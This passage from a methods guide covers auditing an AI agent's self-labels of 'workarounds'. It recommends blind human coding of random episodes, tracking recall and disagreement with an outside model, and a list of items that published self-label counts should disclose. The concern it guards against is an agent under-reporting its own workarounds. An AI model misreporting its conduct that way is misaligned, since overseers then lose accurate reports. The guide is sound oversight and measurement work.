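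Some changes come without an announcement, such as when a provider updates a model or users start asking for different things. To catch these, the auditors can have human coders label 100 random episodes each week without seeing the agent's labels. Mixing in a few old episodes with settled labels shows whether the coders' own standards are drifting.

Each month, the auditors compare the human rate with the agent's rate for the same episodes. They should also track recall, but a month of this sample contains only about 30 workarounds. If recall fell from 33% to 17%, one month of new labels usually wouldn't be enough to show the drop clearly, but comparing three months with the previous three usually would be. To get a faster warning, the auditors can have an outside model label every episode and watch how often it disagrees with the agent. A sudden rise in disagreement is a good reason to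 order more human labels right away, although it doesn't show whether the agent or the outside model has changed.

### What a report on self-labels should disclose

Anyone who publishes counts based on self-labels should give the details already recommended for agreement tests, such as the codebook, the full table of labels and the exact model and prompt versions. They should also disclose:

- whether the model assigned labels in the same reply, later in the conversation or in a new one
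- every other combination of model, prompt and settings that the researchers tried
- the raw count and the corrected count, with the name of the correction
- recall and specificity for each model and period, with the number of true cases behind each recall figure
- when the researchers drew the human sample, and what has changed since
- a confidence interval, and which sources of uncertainty it covers
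- what the labels are used for, including any effect on the model's training or release
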